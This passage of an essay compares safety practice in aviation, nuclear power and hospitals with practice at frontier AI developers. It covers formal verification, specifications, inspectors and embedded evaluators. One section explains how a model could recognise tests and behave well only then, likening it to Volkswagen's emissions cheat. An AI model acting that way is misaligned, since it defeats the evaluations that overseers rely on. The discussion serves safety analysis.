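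The Truman veterans' hospital provides a better test, because researchers compared it with the other hospitals in the veterans' system. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* reports that its safety culture and reporting improved more than elsewhere. Its rate of serious events did not, but deaths and complications improved immediately compared with the other hospitals. A review, *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, describes similar results there from 2016 to 2018. Staff reported more minor events, potentially serious events became less common, and actual serious events did not clearly change.

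Hospitals can also lose their safety gains. In *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Reducing Serious Safety Events*, Ehret, Hemway and colleagues (2025) report that serious events had increased at children's hospitals across the United States. They largely blame a surge of patients in the winter of 2022–2023, which made experienced staff leave faster. A growing AI company has a related problem, since each new employee has to learn the habits the company is trying to establish.

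The eight-year figure therefore reflects one group's experience and is neither a minimum nor typical. As Raemon himself pointed out, mistakes in that group's field usually show up sooner than they do in AI research.

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, gives a reason to start early that does not depend on any graph, which is that a culture is hard to change once it has formed. He argues that culture matters because audits and standards help companies where people care about safety, but turn into box-ticking where they don't. Companies can even cheat, as carmakers did on emissions tests. He expects a safety culture to be harder to build in AI than in aviation because people in AI disagree about the risks, the worst harms are rare and would mostly fall on others, and many companies have inherited the start-up habit of moving fast.

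Manheim is right that audits need a safety culture, but a company does not have to develop that culture first. Philadelphia Electric changed its leaders only after the regulator had closed Peach Bottom and other utilities had pressured the company. Hudson thinks companies have to pass through a box-ticking stage as they develop a safety culture. Even an audit that staff treat as a formality may leave records that a better manager can use later.

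### Why AI could move faster

The people who built aviation's safety system had to invent much of it. Countries agreed on some of the first international rules in 1919, and the International Civil Aviation Organization dates from 1947. Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, thinks AI can make the same progress much faster because people already know what they are trying to build. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, he predicts real progress on global rules within the decade.

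Borrowing methods from other industries saves time in writing rules, but lack of a method was rarely what delayed these industries. The Atomic Energy Commission produced its quality rule about two years after the Zion dispute, partly by adapting what defence and space contractors already did. Good evidence that nuclear inspectors were finding badly run plants took another 24 years to appear. Drug manufacturers could have studied the Pentagon's quality standard from 1959 onwards, but the FDA didn't finalise its own guidance until 2006.

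Lack of agreement may be a bigger obstacle. Alan Tan, who studies aviation law at the National University of Singapore, told the newspaper that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, but people don't agree much on how much priority safety should have in AI.

The small number of frontier AI developers should make adoption faster. If a handful of companies changed their practices, most of the leading models would be covered. Safety improvements didn't spread among boiler owners because thousands of them had to decide separately.

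### How much checking can AI do?

AI's most distinctive advantage is that it can do some of the checking itself. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

An ordinary software test tries some inputs and looks for errors. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every input the proof covers, and a computer checks each step. For example, one proof shows that certain programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This work used to be extremely slow, and experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

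Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier trial in which Claude could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification when translating material from one proof language to another. If the same speed-up applied to seL4, the 20 person-years would shrink to about three weeks. That is only an illustration, because a translator starts with material that somebody has already worked out.

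The proofs are strong evidence that AI can shorten technical work. But people still have to decide which property to prove, and a software library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its user" as a statement that a computer could prove about a large neural network.

Some recent errors at AI companies are much easier to specify. For example, "the scorer never receives the model's reasoning" is a statement about ordinary software. OpenAI's automated search for cases where this was false shows that a company can check such statements across past training runs. A company could build many of these checks in months, whether or not its culture changes.

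Acting on errors is harder than finding them. Someone has to be willing to report bad news, and someone else has to stop work in response. A faster search would have helped little at Davis-Besse, where workers had already reported the corrosion, or at Dulles, where the FAA already knew that pilots misunderstood their clearances.

Recent dismissals at OpenAI suggest that a company can easily damage employees' willingness to report problems. In October 2026 it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account.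 Outsiders can't tell which side is right, but employees who believe Balesni and Korbak may hesitate to report a problem.

People can come to trust a reporting system quickly. Pilots trusted NASA's within months because the agency could not punish them. A similar system for AI staff could also start quickly, but it would be harder to run inside a company that can fire the person reporting.

### Can anyone write the specification?

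A deeper objection is that older industries' methods may not work on AI, however quickly companies adopt them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has long disagreed. In 2021 he called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made. A year later he wrote, "We just have to sit down and actually write a damn specification". He imagined hundreds of pages listing how a system should behave in different applications and how much error would be acceptable.

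Steven Byrnes, who worked at an engineering company before moving to AI safety, replied in February 2026 in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things a capable person can.) His former colleagues built equipment that had to work the first time, including a sensor for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what the sensor had to measure and the conditions it would operate in. They also understood it well enough to predict its performance, and they tested it against those predictions. A surprising result could reveal a gap in their understanding even if the sensor passed.

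Byrnes then imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. Such an AI would be valuable because it could do things its makers had not thought of, so they could not specify its actions in detail.

One answer is to specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes thinks this moves the problem without solving it. A capable AI that followed the letter of the list could find loopholes in it, however long it was. If the AI reliably followed the spirit, one line telling it not to do bad things would be enough, but nobody knows how to build such an AI.

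Readers of his essay raised two better objections. One pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, covering weapons, medicine and many other topics, and that these get longer as the models improve. Another suggested starting with narrow tasks, such as making a model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to showing that a car performs perfectly on a warm, dry indoor track, which is useful but does not show how the car will perform at high speed in cold rain.

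Byrnes calls the practices of older industries the bare minimum for getting a new system right the first time, so his argument is not a reason to ignore them. He faults AI companies for lacking both the understanding and the culture to use them. He and Achiam disagree mainly about whether a long specification would help. It probably would for today's products, since testers need to know what counts as an error. Byrnes has the stronger case when it comes to a future system that acts on its own for years.

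### What aircraft engineers would ask for

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, drawing on long experience with critical software. They divide the work of making an aircraft system safe into eight steps. The table groups these steps and shows where a general-purpose AI model causes problems.

| Steps | For an autopilot | For a general-purpose model |
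|---|---|---|
| Describe the surroundings and what the system must do | Aircraft, weather and sensors; hold a chosen altitude within limits | The developer does not know where customers will use it |
| Find the hazards, set safety requirements and check that they cover the hazards | A sudden dive; no single fault may cause a catastrophe | The hazards depend on each use, so application builders must find many of them |
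| Specify how the system works, then build and verify it | Engineers review and test the code against the specification | Nobody understands in detail how training produced its behaviour |
| Argue from all the evidence that the system is safe enough | Reviewers can challenge the argument before the aircraft flies | Trying to provoke bad behaviour gives very low confidence that none remains |

Bloomfield and Rushby state that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that software met its requirements. Software-related accidents came from faults in the requirements themselves. The 737 MAX's engineers, for example, did not deal properly with the hazard of one faulty sensor. AI-written proofs therefore speed up a step that aviation already does well, but they do much less for the steps where mistakes have led to accidents, in which people have to imagine what could go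 wrong.

The same paper suggests a way to make progress without understanding the whole model. A nuclear plant's protection system monitors a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, rather than everything in the reactor core, and acts when they leave a safe range. An AI company could similarly put a simple, well-tested guard around a model, for instance to block an agent from opening an unauthorised internet connection. This would work less well when the danger is harder to recognise, such as bad advice hidden in a long report.

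A second AI model could also check the first, but how much this helps depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each model misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss only 1%. If the second is a copy of the first, it may miss the same faults, and the two together would still miss close to 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby warn engineers not to assume independence.

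They also point out that the most critical systems need failure rates so low that nobody can reach them just by trying harder. A typical target is fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for the sampled bottles. That is roughly 340,000 years for one machine. AI has an unusual advantage, because a company could get that many hours by running a million copies of a model for four months. But those hours count only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

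### When the system can tell that it is being tested

Unlike a drug tablet, an AI model might behave better because someone is testing it, and a developer can make this worse by accident. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer explains the danger in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Engineers distinguish between evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, and hidden ones, such as a flat spare that the driver discovers only in an emergency. Developers sometimes set traps to see whether a model will deceive them. If they then train the model to pass those traps, it may become more honest, or it may get better at spotting the traps, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

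This makes the sampling calculations that work for bottles less reliable for AI. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. With 300 realistic tests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 95%. If the model recognises 270 of them as tests and behaves well on those, only 30 are informative and the chance falls to 26%, though the developer would still report 300 tests.

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during those tests. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Monitoring real use can likewise help AI developers find models that behave differently when tested, but it helps less if a model misbehaves only in a rare situation where the first failure would be catastrophic.

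The MIRI essay also argues that AI companies lack the failure data that older industries use to estimate risk. Oil and gas companies routinely accept, very roughly, a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a death from a single source. NASA accepts a one-in-270 chance of losing the crew on a mission. To put AI on the same scale, the engineer uses a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% to 10%, and concludes that a mature industry would halt work at that level of risk. The comparison is shaky, as the engineer partly concedes, because it sets opinions about a whole field's future against yearly failure rates for one plant. It is easier to defend the complaint that no major developer has published an estimate of the risk left after its safeguards.

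### Inspectors from rival companies

Several writers in 2026 proposed a way for AI companies to adopt part of the nuclear industry's system without first solving these engineering problems. David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies should inspect each other as nuclear utilities do. He sits on the advisory board of the nuclear industry's institute, so he knows it well but is not neutral about it. He also told KPBS, in *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, that the utilities' inspections began as a non-binding arrangement.

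Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath makes a similar proposal in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Rival companies would evaluate each other's models before release, share safety information securely and agree on limits for certain capabilities. Independent auditors would check that they complied. He notes that American support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, although only one plant had melted down. Elon Musk has also suggested peer review before major releases, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

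Secrecy would make it harder for AI companies to lend staff as inspectors, as nuclear utilities do. The nuclear institute has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). An engineer on loan from one utility learns few valuable secrets by watching another run its reactor, but an OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model could learn things worth billions of dollars. Victor doubts that AI companies would lend their best people, and suggests hiring engineers permanently at competitive salaries instead. This would protect secrets better, but inspectors would no longer take good habits back to the companies that lent them.

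Rivalry also affects what inspectors might recommend. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a competitor, whereas a nuclear utility that delayed a restart did not. There are also so few AI developers that a company that received a bad report would know its main competitor had helped write it. Bhardwaj acknowledges that large developers could use shared safety rules to keep out smaller ones, or treat the scheme as publicity.

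Victor thinks the lack of a threat of government action is perhaps the biggest problem. The nuclear institute could push harder because the NRC could close a plant. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and asked them to accept outside evaluators voluntarily. AI developers do face some threat, however. The European Commission can enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry. Neither regulator has yet shown that it would stop a developer whose peers judged it unsafe.

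Even in the nuclear industry, several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join the institute, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). These start-ups did not own reactors when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and AI companies have not yet had an equivalent accident.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, mostly from weapons and arms control. It argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because a difference can show why a policy would fail. This approach suits the proposed inspectorate. The nuclear case shows that the inspectorate would need members who fear each other's accidents and an outside authority that can act on its findings, but it is not evidence that AI companies could set one up in eight months.

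### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different arrangement in September 2026, in which each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its stated practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea.

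Access to training records would help evaluators catch errors like those Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, but it would not make the evaluators independent. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Other evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

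The steamboat inspectors of 1838 also depended on fees from the owners they inspected. The comparison is not exact, because Accenture has a reputation to protect and far more resources, but an evaluator that might lose other work by writing a critical report has a reason to soften it. Anthropic says that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it is discussing trials with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

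On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to make some of this compulsory. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he proposed five rules, including embedded evaluators and mandatory testing by the government or licensed outsiders. Another would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Authorities could also block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards. Amodei argued that even one company breaking its voluntary promises could endanger the public.

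Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait first. It has also postponed the start of training for its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. These steps show that a developer can slow down without a law or an accident, though 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants Congress to require.

### Eight years and six weeks

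Between November 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, with Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in between. That is a new model about every six weeks, not counting its smaller models. At that pace, an eight-year programme would span more than 60 models.

AI capabilities can also change a great deal in that time. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An eight-year reform would take twice as long.

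The comparison shows that a company cannot overhaul its routines between one model and the next, so it will train and release each model with the routines it has at the time. A fault can spread across several models before anyone investigates. Anthropic's larger scoring error affected at least four. At this pace, a 90-day wait would span about two release intervals, and a six-month check on whether a remedy had worked would span four.

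But the number of releases does not measure how fast the danger grows. An update may add almost no risk, while a model used only internally may add a lot. Frequent releases can also help a company learn. A developer that checks its training process with every model gets about eight chances a year to see whether its last correction worked, while a utility building a reactor may wait a decade for its next attempt. Airlines and hospitals changed their habits while they kept operating.

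It would be better to compare how long a developer takes to find and permanently fix a fault with how long remains before such a fault could cause a disaster. Developers could measure the time to a fix from their own records, but estimates of the time remaining depend on forecasts of AI's abilities, about which experts disagree widely.
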